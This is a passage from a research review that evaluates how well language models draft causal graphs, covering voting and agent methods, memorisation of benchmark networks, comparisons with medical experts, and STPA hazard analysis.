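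The voters are one model in different roles, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent. On ten networks, voting did significantly better than a one-prompt method with review when the model was GPT-3.5, but not when it was GPT-4 or Llama 2. GPT-3.5's drafts also differed from each other the most, which would fit voting helping more when drafts make different errors, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Voting also does not recover arrows that most drafts omit. On a network for diagnosing liver disease, the GPT-4 panel missed 118 of the 123 arrows.

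Errors should be more independent when the models come from different companies. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) merged 18 answers from small Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commercial models for each of 26 networks. They averaged the probabilities that the models gave for each arrow instead of counting votes. The merged answers contained about 60% of the true connections, and 96% of those pointed the right way. Of the false arrows, 31% skipped a mediator and only 7% were true arrows reversed.

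The result for direction looks much better than that of Kumar and colleagues, whose models accepted over a third of the backward arrows. Part of the reason may be that a model can accept both directions when it is asked about each separately. But Kumar and colleagues also had the model choose between the two directions and no arrow, and found that separate questions did not account for all the errors. They also used different models and graphs, so the gap has no single clear explanation.

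Disagreement may show which arrows need checking, even when voting doesn't improve a draft. Kumar and colleagues found that agreement between models, or between differently worded prompts, was on average a better guide to correctness than a model's stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Critics and arbiters

Models can also review each other's arguments. In *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a "decider" proposes arrows among three variables, a "critic" looks for flaws, and an "arbiter" rules if they disagree. Each pair of variables appears in many groups of three, so the share of those groups that produced an arrow serves as a measure of confidence in it. The system then uses a language model to remove direct arrows that an indirect path already explains. If a loop remains, the system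 deletes the loop's lowest-confidence arrow.

This guarantees a valid DAG but not an accurate one. The agents perfectly reproduced Cancer, a five-variable network. On Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, their F1 was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for a single plain prompt, and their Hamming distance was 93, about twice the 46 an empty graph would get. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 56 variables, their F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the plain prompt, but they added so many false arrows that their Hamming distance was more than twice the plain prompt's.

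### High scores on famous graphs

The perfect score on Cancer illustrates a problem with much of the early evidence. In 2023, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, drew attention to the field. It was one of the first studies to find that language models were good at telling which of two variables causes the other. LLM-BFS later reached an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a 1988 network of eight variables related to lung disease. Such results encouraged the view that language models could outperform statistical algorithms without looking at any data.

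But Asia, Cancer and Alarm are all in bnlearn, a public repository of Bayesian networks that researchers have used for decades. A model may have seen the answers during training, in which case its score says little about how it would do on a new problem. Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, later helped to investigate this. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 three reconstruction tests:

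1. Given the name of a network and some of its variables, list the remaining variables.
2. Given the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, list the remaining arrows.
3. Given the name and part of the graph, complete both the variables and the arrows.

The hints ranged from 0% to 75%. The table shows F1 scores with no hint, so in the first and third tests the model had only the network's name.

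| Network | Test 1: variables | Test 2: arrows, given the variables | Test 3: arrows, given only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 recalled the small networks almost perfectly. It failed the third test on Asia when given no hint, but completed the graph perfectly when given a quarter of the variables. For Child and Alarm, it could list every variable but fewer than half of the arrows.

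Some of these tests provide better evidence than others. In the Cancer network, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which affects X-ray results and breathing. A model could work out those arrows from the variable names without having seen the graph, so a perfect score on the second test doesn't prove memorisation. The first test is more convincing for a network like Alarm, because nobody could deduce its 37 specific variables from its name. The scores are also inconsistent. When no hint is given, the first and third tests both ask for Asia's variables from its name alone, but GPT-4 scored 0.75 on one and 0.25 on the other.

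### Newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs published after 2021 and tested a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended that year. Experts had built three of the graphs, one about Alzheimer's disease and two about COVID-19. The fourth is about bus delays in Stockholm. Its full structure is unknown, and experts specified only some arrows that must be present and some that must be absent.

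| Graph | Variables | Arrows | F1, pairwise | F1, LLM-BFS | Best F1 of a statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | not run | 0.05 | 0.04 |

LLM-BFS's F1 score fell from 0.93 on the Asia graph to a highlighted 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph (0.56 in the paper's full results). On the Alzheimer's graph, it did about as well as the best statistical method, which had to work from simulated data. On the respiratory graph, 90% of the arrows LLM-BFS proposed were right, but it found only 45% of the true ones.

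Memorisation is probably not the only reason for the drop. The Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many arrows as Asia, it includes specialised measurements from brain scans, and the experts who built it disagreed about many of its arrows. A model with no memory of either graph would probably still do better on Asia. The experiment shows that scores on classic networks predict performance on new ones poorly, but it does not show how much of the drop is due to memorisation.

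Srivastava and colleagues also tested two models trained after the new graphs came out, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1. GPT-4 Turbo performed similarly to the older GPT-4, doing better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the respiratory one. Although it could have seen the new graphs in training, its scores on them stayed below the level reached on Asia. With Llama 3.1, the pairwise method beat LLM-BFS, so the best prompting method may depend on the model.

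### Evidence against memorisation

Other researchers have also found that models can recall a few famous graphs, but that this recall explains only some of their performance. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* tests whether gpt-5-nano can list the arrows of five networks from their names and a few words of description. The model reproduced the Asia network except for a variable that combines two others. It got two of the 15 arrows in a football-betting network and none in a property-investment network. For SimSUM, a recent network about respiratory disease, only five of the 20 variables it listed were in the real graph. It gave no answer for the Alarm network.

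For each of these networks, the same model also answered questions about pairs of variables on which statistical algorithms disagreed. It did well on two networks that it could not recite, football and SimSUM. It chose the right direction every time for both, and judged whether a causal relationship existed with 92% accuracy for football and 76% for SimSUM. Across the five networks, it averaged 93% accuracy on direction and 66% on existence.

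In *CausalGraphBench*, Babakov and colleagues looked for a link between memory and accuracy. GPT-4o made 0.06 errors per true arrow on the two small networks it could recall, compared with 0.80 on other small graphs. It also knew the variables of the Alarm network, but made 1.43 errors per true arrow on it, compared with 0.98 on other graphs of similar size. Knowing a network's variables seems to help a model little unless it has also learned the arrows.

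Recall tests can also wrongly suggest that a model has memorized a network. In their 2024 study, Babakov and colleagues asked models to list the variables of networks from particular papers, including two papers that do not exist. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 produced plausible lists for the nonexistent papers too, so a plausible list is evidence of memory only if it closely matches the real one. Failure to recite a graph is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, since the model may decline to answer or need a different prompt. GPT-4 scored zero when Srivastava and colleagues gave it the Alzheimer's graph's name and variables and asked it to list the arrows, but it scored 0.56 on the same graph with LLM-BFS.

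### What renaming variables can rule out

Some researchers try to prevent recall by renaming the variables. *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach along with two direct probes for recall. The paper describes a system, also called DMCD, in which GPT-5.2 drafts a whole graph and then revises it in light of statistical tests. The researchers work for Causify AI, which develops the system, and tested it on graphs from engineering, environmental science and IT monitoring, none of them classics like Asia.

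In the first probe, GPT-5.2 had to complete a distinctive sentence from each paper that introduced a benchmark, and it made up plausible but wrong endings. In the second, it had to identify each paper from the descriptions of the variables, and it either failed to name a paper or named the wrong one.

The researchers then renamed the variables in two ways. For a simulated chemical plant, they removed the descriptions and left only the labels X1, X2 and so on, which the published reference graph also uses. F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, which suggests that the model had not memorised the arrows between those labels. But it could still have learned the plant's structure under the usual engineering terms, which only the descriptions contained, because the plant has been a standard test case since 1993.

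For the other datasets, the researchers used neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset names, but kept the meaning. F1 was 0.79 on the environmental data, compared with 0.75 before, and reached 0.88 on the IT data. On two versions of the data from one IT system, it fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49. The model probably didn't rely on exact wording, but it could still have recognised the system from its description or read about the same causal relationships elsewhere.

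Srivastava and colleagues point out that a model that has only memorised scientific facts could still save a scientist time by filling in the known parts of a graph. This may help less in AI risk analysis, because many of the relevant relationships are too new for anyone to have written much about them.

New names can also reveal the answer. For example, Kitson and Constantinou replaced "asia" with "endemic_travel" and described the network as "respiratory_diagnosis". They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full definition of each network, including its arrows, to produce the names and descriptions. They acknowledge that the descriptions may carry some causal information. Renaming can distort a variable's meaning too, which would make a model look worse than it is.

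### How current the evidence is

Most of these scores come from old or small models. GPT-5.2 is the most capable of them, and its results include corrections based on data. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) covers much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but tests whether they can run effective experiments, a different skill from drafting a graph from a list of variables.

Stronger models would probably draw better graphs, but the improvement may be uneven. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, models with 31 to 72 billion parameters had a higher average F1 than models with 4 to 14 billion on five of the six graphs. The largest gain, from 0.48 to 0.68, was on a version of Asia, the only graph that any of the models showed signs of having memorised. F1 also rose on the COVID-19 graph, from 0.28 to 0.40, without signs of memorisation. On the two largest graphs, it rose by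 0.04 for the one with 70 variables and did not rise for the one with 186.

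## Comparisons with experts in epidemiology and medicine

Epidemiologists draw causal graphs to decide which variables to adjust for, so medical researchers have compared language models directly with the specialists whose work the models might shorten. Specialists disagree about these graphs, run out of time and leave variables out, so a model's graph can differ from theirs without being wrong.

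### How experts build a graph

Experts usually build causal graphs by combining a literature search with workshops and written review. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for online consultations in English primary care, in which patients and staff exchange written messages. Twenty people attended a workshop of two and a half hours: three patients, six health care professionals, six researchers, three health service commissioners and two industry representatives. They brainstormed in small groups. The research team then planned to connect every pair of variables and ask the group which arrows it could safely remove, since leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including one. There wasn't enough time, so the team completed the arrows afterwards and emailed the graphs to participants for comment.

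The research team had also drawn a graph from the literature. For the effect of online consultations on hospital use, it shared seven confounders with one workshop group's graph, including patients' age, income and health. The researchers' graph had six more, including patients' gender and waiting times for other kinds of appointment. The workshop group's graph had two that the researchers had missed, patients' level of English and their digital literacy. The final graph included all 15.

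These figures roughly show how well two groups of people agree. If the researchers' 13 confounders are the reference, the workshop group's nine have a precision of 7/9 and a recall of 7/13, for an F1 of 0.64. The group had half an hour to discuss this outcome and might have done better with more time.

Experts sometimes start from a draft. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, built a graph to support diagnosis in an emergency department. A core team of four drafted a framework, and a wider group of clinicians and laboratory specialists confirmed, corrected or extended it in workshops. The core team then described every arrow in writing and asked for more comments. They decided against a full Delphi study because many of the arrows followed an obvious order in time and caused little disagreement.

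The team turned the graph into a Bayesian network. Most of the probabilities came from 431 episodes of suspected infection, and experts supplied starting estimates for variables that nobody can observe directly. Given one episode in which the laboratory grew *E. coli* and one in which it didn't, the network assigned a higher probability of *E. coli* growth to the first about 86% of the time. This is good evidence that the network predicts well but weaker evidence that its arrows are correct, because a Markov equivalent graph could predict equally well.

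A language model could write the core team's first draft without changing the rest of this procedure. Some researchers already work this way. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* (2025) gave GPT-4 only the names of the variables and had it propose arrows between them, using it as an "imperfect domain expert" alongside clinicians and the literature.

### What counts as the right answer

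Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modelling Agents*, built the Alzheimer's graph on which LLM-BFS scored an F1 of 0.54. They worked with five specialists in neurology or neuroradiology, whose individual graphs differed substantially. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the final graph keeps every arrow that at least two of the five supported. An arrow can count as correct even though three of the five experts left it out. Requiring three supporters could have removed some arrows from the reference graph and changed LLM-BFS's score.

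So an F1 of 0.54 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one specialist would score against the other four. The 0.64 from the online consultation workshop suggests that the specialist's score would be well below 1, although the comparison is indirect because that figure concerns lists of confounders rather than arrows.

Experts can also all be wrong to leave out the same arrow. Abdulaal and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4 proposes arrows and a statistical model tests them against patient data. The system proposed an arrow from biological sex to the build-up of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease. None of the five experts had drawn that arrow, but laboratory research has since linked a protein that is more abundant in females to tau build-up. Scoring the system against the experts' graph would count the arrow as a mistake.

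### The Coronary Drug Project

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, compared language models with three generations of experts on one well-studied problem from the Coronary Drug Project. This randomised trial, active from 1965 to 1985, tested drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. Among the men given a placebo, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower for those who took it as instructed than for those who didn't. A placebo should have little effect on survival, so most of this gap presumably comes from confounders, such as how ill the men already were.

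In 1980, the trial's researchers adjusted for a list of variables and reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later researchers reduced it to 2.5 points with better-chosen variables and better statistical methods. Experts have thus produced three lists of confounders: the original from 1980, a revision from 2016, and a 2024 graph for which specialists added some variables and removed others for lack of evidence. Eleanor Murray worked on the second and third lists and on the comparison with language models. Huntington-Klein and Murray added 60 variables that they considered very unlikely to be confounders, such as blood type and far-sightedness, for a total of 172 candidates. Some variables are counted twice because the trial measured them at the start and during follow-up.

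The models tested were GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, all released in 2024. The direct method used one question, which was whether a variable is a confounder when estimating how taking a medication affects mortality. The indirect method used two questions, about the variable's effects on the decision to take the medication and on mortality. GPT-4o and Claude answered every question ten times, but o1-preview answered each only once, so the table has no consistency figures for it.

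| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a confounder, direct question | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Called a confounder, indirect questions | 90% | 82% | 94% |
| Same answer all ten times, direct | 65% | 63% | – |
| Same answer all ten times, indirect | 76% | 40% | – |
| Changed category when the options changed order | 37% | 66% | – |
| Switched between "never" and "always" when the options changed order | 5% | 16% | – |

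When asked the direct question, the models recognised most of the confounders on the 1980 list but only 53% to 63% of those that experts added in 2024. They were more likely to accept variables that the 2024 experts had removed than variables those experts had added.

When asked the indirect questions, Claude and o1-preview accepted most of the candidate variables. Huntington-Klein and Murray count Claude's answers to these questions among the better results, but Claude accepted 65% to 74% of the variables that experts rejected, along with 80% to 86% of those they selected. Suppose that half of 100 candidate variables are true confounders, and take the middle of each range. Claude would accept about 42 of the 50 confounders and 35 of the other 50. Confounders would make up about 54% of the resulting list of 77 variables, compared with 50% of the original candidates.

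The harm from the extra variables depends on what they are. Adjusting for blood type only wastes a little data, but adjusting for something the medication causes could hide the effect the analyst wants to measure.

### Problems with the comparison

The indirect method makes the models appear to claim causation more often than they did. Huntington-Klein and Murray counted an answer as a yes if it said that the variable has a causal effect, but also if it said that the variable and mortality are statistically related and neither causes the other. A model could therefore deny both causal links and still be listed in the table as calling the variable a confounder. Because the published shares combine the two answers, the share of variables for which the models claimed both causal links could be well below 82% to 94%.

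One reason for this choice is that a variable can stand in for a confounder without being a cause itself. One example in the study's prompts is daily aspirin, which people with serious heart problems often take with other heart drugs. But the choice resembles the older practice of selecting any variable associated with both treatment and outcome. Rodrigues and colleagues warn that this practice can lead analysts to miss real confounders and adjust for variables they should leave alone.

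The list of supposed non-confounders has problems too. It includes cigarettes per day and insulin use, apparently because the trial recorded them for only some participants. But smoking and diabetes are on the 2024 list of confounders, so a model that labeled cigarettes per day a confounder lost credit for a sensible answer. Another 25 of the 60 items are expected side effects or breakdown products of the trial's active drugs. Men on a placebo would not get side effects from those drugs, but the prompt mentioned only "a certain medication X", so it was reasonable to answer that stomach pain might make someone stop taking the medication.

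The models may also have failed on the 2016 list because the answer options didn't fit its new variables well. All ten variables added in 2016 were already on the 1980 list, but as measured at the start of the trial. The 2016 list added the same variables as measured during follow-up, such as whether a man was taking diuretics by then. These can be effects of earlier adherence as well as causes of later adherence, so they are partly mediators and partly confounders. The models could answer only "confounder", "not a confounder" or "not sure".

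These problems mean that the study probably understates how much the models knew, but they don't explain why the models contradicted themselves. Moving "not sure" from the last answer option to the first changed how GPT-4o classified two-thirds of the variables. Many of those changes were small. Variables were classified as "never", "sometimes" or "always" a confounder, and one different answer out of ten can move a variable from "always" to "sometimes". But for 16% of variables, GPT-4o switched from "never" to "always" or the reverse.

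Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) noticed this kind of instability early on. In *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, they tested GPT-3 on four medical graphs with three or four variables each. For every possible arrow, they checked whether the model gave a higher score to a sentence asserting the arrow or to one denying it. On a graph about alcohol, starting the sentences with "According to medical doctors" raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.83. On a graph about diabetes, the same words lowered it from 0.67 to 0.33. The alcohol graph has only six possible arrows, so the whole improvement comes from three changed answers. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but GPT-4o was still unreliable in this respect on a much larger set of variables.

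Inconsistent answers are still somewhat informative. Both Claude and GPT-4o were more consistent when Huntington-Klein and Murray left out the supposed non-confounders. With the indirect questions, the share of variables on which GPT-4o gave the same answer every time rose from 40% to 48%, and Claude's rose from 76% to 81%. An analyst could treat inconsistent answers about a variable as a reason to examine it more closely, but not as a reliable way to classify it.

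### Whether checking a draft saves any work

Huntington-Klein and Murray argue that a language model's sensitivity to prompts would be acceptable if users could tell which output was better. But they say experts would have to "do the job from top to bottom anyway" to find out, which would make the model redundant.

The argument is convincing if the aim is to replace experts and the drafts are like these. When a model accepts nine out of ten variables, a reviewer who wants an accurate list has to reconsider nearly all of them. The few rejections save little effort because some of them are also wrong.

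The case against using language models is weaker if the aim is to help experts, because judging a suggestion can be easier than thinking of it. In the online consultation study, neither group listed more than 13 of the 15 confounders, and the combined list was longer than either group's. The researchers added digital literacy because someone had mentioned it, without repeating the workshop to find out whether it mattered. The same suggestion from a language model would have been just as useful. The Coronary Drug Project study can't show how often models would suggest useful variables that experts had missed, since its models only judged variables that people had already listed.

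Two drafts can also be compared without expert opinion about individual variables. In this trial, an analyst could adjust for each proposed list and see how close the gap in mortality between men who did and didn't take the placebo comes to zero. This test would not be conclusive, because a list that includes the wrong variables might bring the gap close to zero by accident. It would still be a better measure of a list's usefulness than the percentage of overlap with a list from 1980. Huntington-Klein and Murray did not run this test and compared the models' lists only with the experts' lists. Most problems have no placebo group, though, and an analyst modelling a new AI risk is unlikely to have one.

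The argument also depends on who is using the draft. An epidemiologist can immediately reject far-sightedness as a confounder, but someone without medical training, who would benefit most from a model's medical information, is the least able to spot its mistakes.

### Statins and heart disease

A model that must come up with the variables itself makes a different kind of mistake. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked models for graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They ran four prompt styles on GPT-4o and one of the four on o1, three times each, producing 15 graphs. Fourteen were valid DAGs, and the other had a two-way arrow between statin use and cholesterol, probably because each affects the other over time.

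Aziz and Brookhart judged the graphs' completeness by whether they included the seven factors in a standard score for ten-year cardiovascular risk: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Seven of the 15 graphs contained six of the factors, which is slightly under half rather than the "more than half" reported in the paper's abstract. The other eight contained five. The most complete graphs came from asking GPT-4o to work step by step. All three of o1's graphs left out cholesterol, although people take statins to lower it.

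None of the 15 graphs included race, so voting among them could not have added it. Aziz and Brookhart consider the omission serious because cardiovascular disease affects racial groups differently and a graph without race may hide some of the causes.

But the risk score is a tool for prediction, not a causal graph. It has no arrows, so a draft could match it by including all seven factors even if it connected every one backwards. A factor that predicts heart disease also isn't a confounder if it doesn't influence who takes statins. If doctors use such scores to decide whom to treat, most of the factors probably do influence both statin use and heart disease, and the list is a reasonable minimum. A draft still gets no credit for confounders outside the score, such as income, which some of the drafts included.

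The references were less reliable than the variables. Seven of the 15 runs cited sources, and four of those seven cited at least one that doesn't exist. In the three runs where GPT-4o received an example graph, 6 of its 31 references were invented, and others had the wrong author, year or title. Anyone reviewing a draft by reading its justifications would have to spend time looking up invented references, and finding that a reference doesn't exist doesn't prove that the arrow it supports is wrong.

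GPT-4o seemed to accept variables too readily in the Coronary Drug Project and to omit too many in the statin study. It tends to rate a variable as relevant when a prompt asks about it, but may leave the same variable out otherwise. An analyst could ask for a whole graph first and then ask separately about variables that drafts often lack, keeping in mind that the answer will probably be yes.

### One missing arrow on the Alzheimer's graph

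Even when a demographic variable is on the list, a model may fail to connect it. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, draft the Alzheimer's graph in three ways. They used the pairwise method, LLM-BFS, and a method in which the model proposed three complete graphs, merged the best two and revised the result.

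The researchers also used each draft to determine whether sex affects the score on a test of cognitive ability. In the experts' graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects the test score. In simulated data based on that graph, the overall effect of sex on the score is clearly negative.

| Method | Average F1 over five runs | Runs with the right answer about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.59 | 1 of 5 |
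| LLM-BFS | 0.65 | 2 of 5 |
| Propose, merge and revise | 0.69 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the best F1 never estimated the effect of sex correctly. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows from sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The mistake was usually caused by one missing arrow out of 19, from sex to brain volume, and missing one arrow barely changes the F1.

The revision step made the graphs worse. All of the initial drafts had at least one arrow from sex to another variable, and the merged graph still had one in four of the five runs. The revision prompt asked the model to remove weakly justified arrows, and in three of those four runs the model deleted every arrow from sex. Yet the average F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.69 after revision, so a team that judged its procedure only by F1 would have kept the revision step despite losing an arrow it needed.

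Four of the five pairwise drafts included a direct arrow from sex to the test score that the experts' graph lacks, and one led to an effect in the wrong direction. An invented arrow is harder for a reviewer to notice than a variable with no arrows, because it looks like any other arrow. With five runs per method and a single pathway, the study can't establish how common either failure is.

### Adding data and a second model

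*Enhancing Causal Discovery in Chronic Diseases*, a 2025 conference abstract by Kim, Jang and colleagues, presents MAGIC, a system for finding causal links among chronic diseases. Several language models, which the abstract doesn't name, vote on the arrows in the causal graph. The system combines these votes with statistics from a Korean national health survey and published clinical information. The reference graph came from a literature review and expert consensus.

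MAGIC had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.64 for connections, ignoring direction. When the direction also had to be right, precision fell to 0.74 and recall to 0.50. The structural Hamming distance was 27. These figures fit an expert reference graph with 50 arrows, of which the system got 25 right, reversed 7 and missed 18, while adding 2 connections that weren't in the graph (7 + 18 + 2 = 27). If so, 32 of the 34 connections it proposed were in the experts' graph, but 7 of those 32 pointed the wrong way.

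A draft with this pattern of errors is useful if experts will correct it, because they could concentrate on directions and omissions and spend little time on false connections. The same errors would be dangerous in an automatic analysis, where nobody would correct the reversed arrows. The abstract doesn't show how much of the result is due to the language models and how much to the survey data.

*Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) reports a more favourable comparison with experts. The researchers built Bayesian networks from a dataset of 400 people's sleep, stress and lifestyle. GPT-4o and Claude took turns, one proposing 12 relationships and the other confirming 10 of them. The researchers resolved two-way relationships themselves. They compared the resulting networks with one built by human experts, whom they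 describe as having "limited knowledge", and one that a statistical algorithm learned from the data.

Shaposhnyk and colleagues used entropy as their main measure. Entropy is high when a network spreads probability evenly across a variable's possible values and low when it puts most of the probability on one value. The language models' network had an average entropy of 1.42, compared with 1.48 for each of the other two. The researchers interpret the lower entropy as a sign of greater precision and a better structure.

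A network with low entropy makes confident predictions, but they can be wrong. In the example of 1,000 attacks, 350 succeed, so the entropy of success is 0.93 bits. The entropy is the same whichever way the arrow between skill and AI use points, although the two graphs imply very different effects of AI. A network that wrongly gave attacks a 1% chance of success would have an entropy of only 0.08 bits and would look much better by this measure. In a safety analysis, that network would be worse than one that represented the uncertainty.

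The difference between the sleep networks was also small, about 4%, and the experts' network had a lower median entropy than the language models'. The study had no true graph to test any of the networks against. Its more useful result may be the list of missing confounders that the second model suggested, including depression, income and control over one's working hours. An algorithm working from the data alone could not have named these because they were not in the dataset.

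### Newer models

One small comparison on rural dementia care tested a newer language model's whole causal graph against an expert graph, but most other medical studies with newer models test something else.

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tests the skill of naming missing confounders more directly. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini summaries of published studies and asked what the studies might have failed to measure. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named reasonable candidates. They also calculated the E-value, which is how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

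E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

One of the published studies, on smoking, reported effects between 1.259 and 2.132. If these are risk ratios, the E-values run from about 1.8 to 3.7, so a fairly modest confounder could explain the smallest effect but not the largest. The study concluded that unmeasured confounding was not a plausible explanation for any of these effects, whereas the language models drew different conclusions for weak and strong effects. Here the models were more careful than the human experts, although being "reasonable" is a lower standard than finding the most important confounders.

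In *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B judged the associations between variables such as injecting drugs in public, sharing equipment and hepatitis C infection. They usually agreed on whether two variables rise together or move in opposite directions, but differed more on the strength of the link. For sharing equipment and non-fatal overdose, Claude and DeepSeek reported a moderate positive link, while GPT-OSS reported a weak one that was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. These judgements don't test causal knowledge, because a language model could judge every association correctly without knowing which variable causes which.

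Agreement was lower on explicitly causal questions. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 on HIV treatment, drug interactions and side effects. The models were fairly consistent with their own earlier answers but agreed much less with one another. Their consistency was highest for questions about association and lowest for counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Experts agreed only modestly with the models' answers and rated those about association most favourably.

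A few researchers have moved from testing models to designing procedures that use them. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a method for hospital quality improvement that needs a separate causal graph for each patient, far more than clinicians could draw by hand. GPT-5-mini drafts the graphs in five steps, because the researchers doubt that a single prompt would produce valid graphs of this size. The prompts aim for graphs with enough variables to adjust for confounding but small enough to be affordable. Reviewers then see each graph next to the model's reasoning and the patient's original timeline, so they can check the arrows against what happened to the patient and when.

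## Comparisons in engineering safety and decision analysis

In hazard analysis, safety engineers usually build a causal model before anything has gone wrong, so they often have no cases to check it against. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, describe the core of this work as structured reasoning about how an event or condition can result in a loss. An analyst who writes that a stuck valve can overheat a tank, and that the hot water can scald someone, has identified two causal links, even if they are recorded only as a row in a spreadsheet.

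### How STPA works

Several tests of language models in this field use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. It has four steps, shown here for an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the aircraft leaving the runway.
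2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller can command and what feedback it receives. The brake controller commands the brakes and receives the speed of the wheels.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a command that the situation requires, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or not long enough.
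4. Write loss scenarios that explain how the losses could come about. For example, a faulty sensor reports that the wheels have stopped, so the controller releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

The scenario is a causal chain from the faulty sensor to the released brakes, the runway and the injuries. The control structure contains a loop, because braking and wheel speed affect each other, so it is not a DAG. Each scenario, however, follows a single path through that loop. STPA gives the structure of a causal model but does not assign probabilities.

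Language models are usually used in the third and fourth steps, where the number of cases multiplies. A system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per control action, and four kinds of scenario for each of those make 320 scenarios. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the wheel-brake diagram from the method's handbook, lists of losses and hazards, and some examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. The first four unsafe control actions covered all four types: no braking in an emergency landing, braking during takeoff, braking too late after a rejected takeoff, and releasing the brakes too early during landing.

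### How analysts rated the suggestions

Diemert and Weber ran an early test of this kind with a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, now long obsolete. They described three water heaters of increasing complexity and asked 78 questions, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. Both researchers have experience with STPA, and they sorted every word of the answers into one of three categories themselves. Raeisdanaei and colleagues used the same categories but had people familiar with STPA rate whole items.

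| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but not useful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, simplest heater (words) | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| ChatGPT, intermediate heater (words) | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| ChatGPT, most complex heater (words) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, unsafe control actions (items) | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, loss scenarios (items) | 98% | 2% | 0% |

ChatGPT's answers got worse as the heaters got more complex, although even the most complex one was far simpler than most real safety-critical systems. Some of its errors were causal. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. It does, because incoming water can cool the tank. Missing this effect didn't change the answer here, but it could hide the danger of closing the valve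 while the heater is on. Diemert and Weber found that even wrong explanations could give them useful ideas, a benefit their percentages don't measure.

The 98% for loss scenarios overstates how useful they would be to an analyst. The lists given to GPT-4o included hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. One described a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings on the grounds that a scenario may be linked directly to a hazard. But someone analysing an aircraft's brakes would have at most 27 useful scenarios out of 50. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training.

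In a second test, GPT-4o judged 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five systems and found every link in the handbook. It also added links that the handbook lacks, and only half of its links for a radiation therapy machine matched the handbook's. Some of the extra links seem right, such as the one between a non-patient's unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical injury to a patient or non-patient. As with the pairwise method for drawing causal graphs, asking about one link at a time led to few omissions and many additions.

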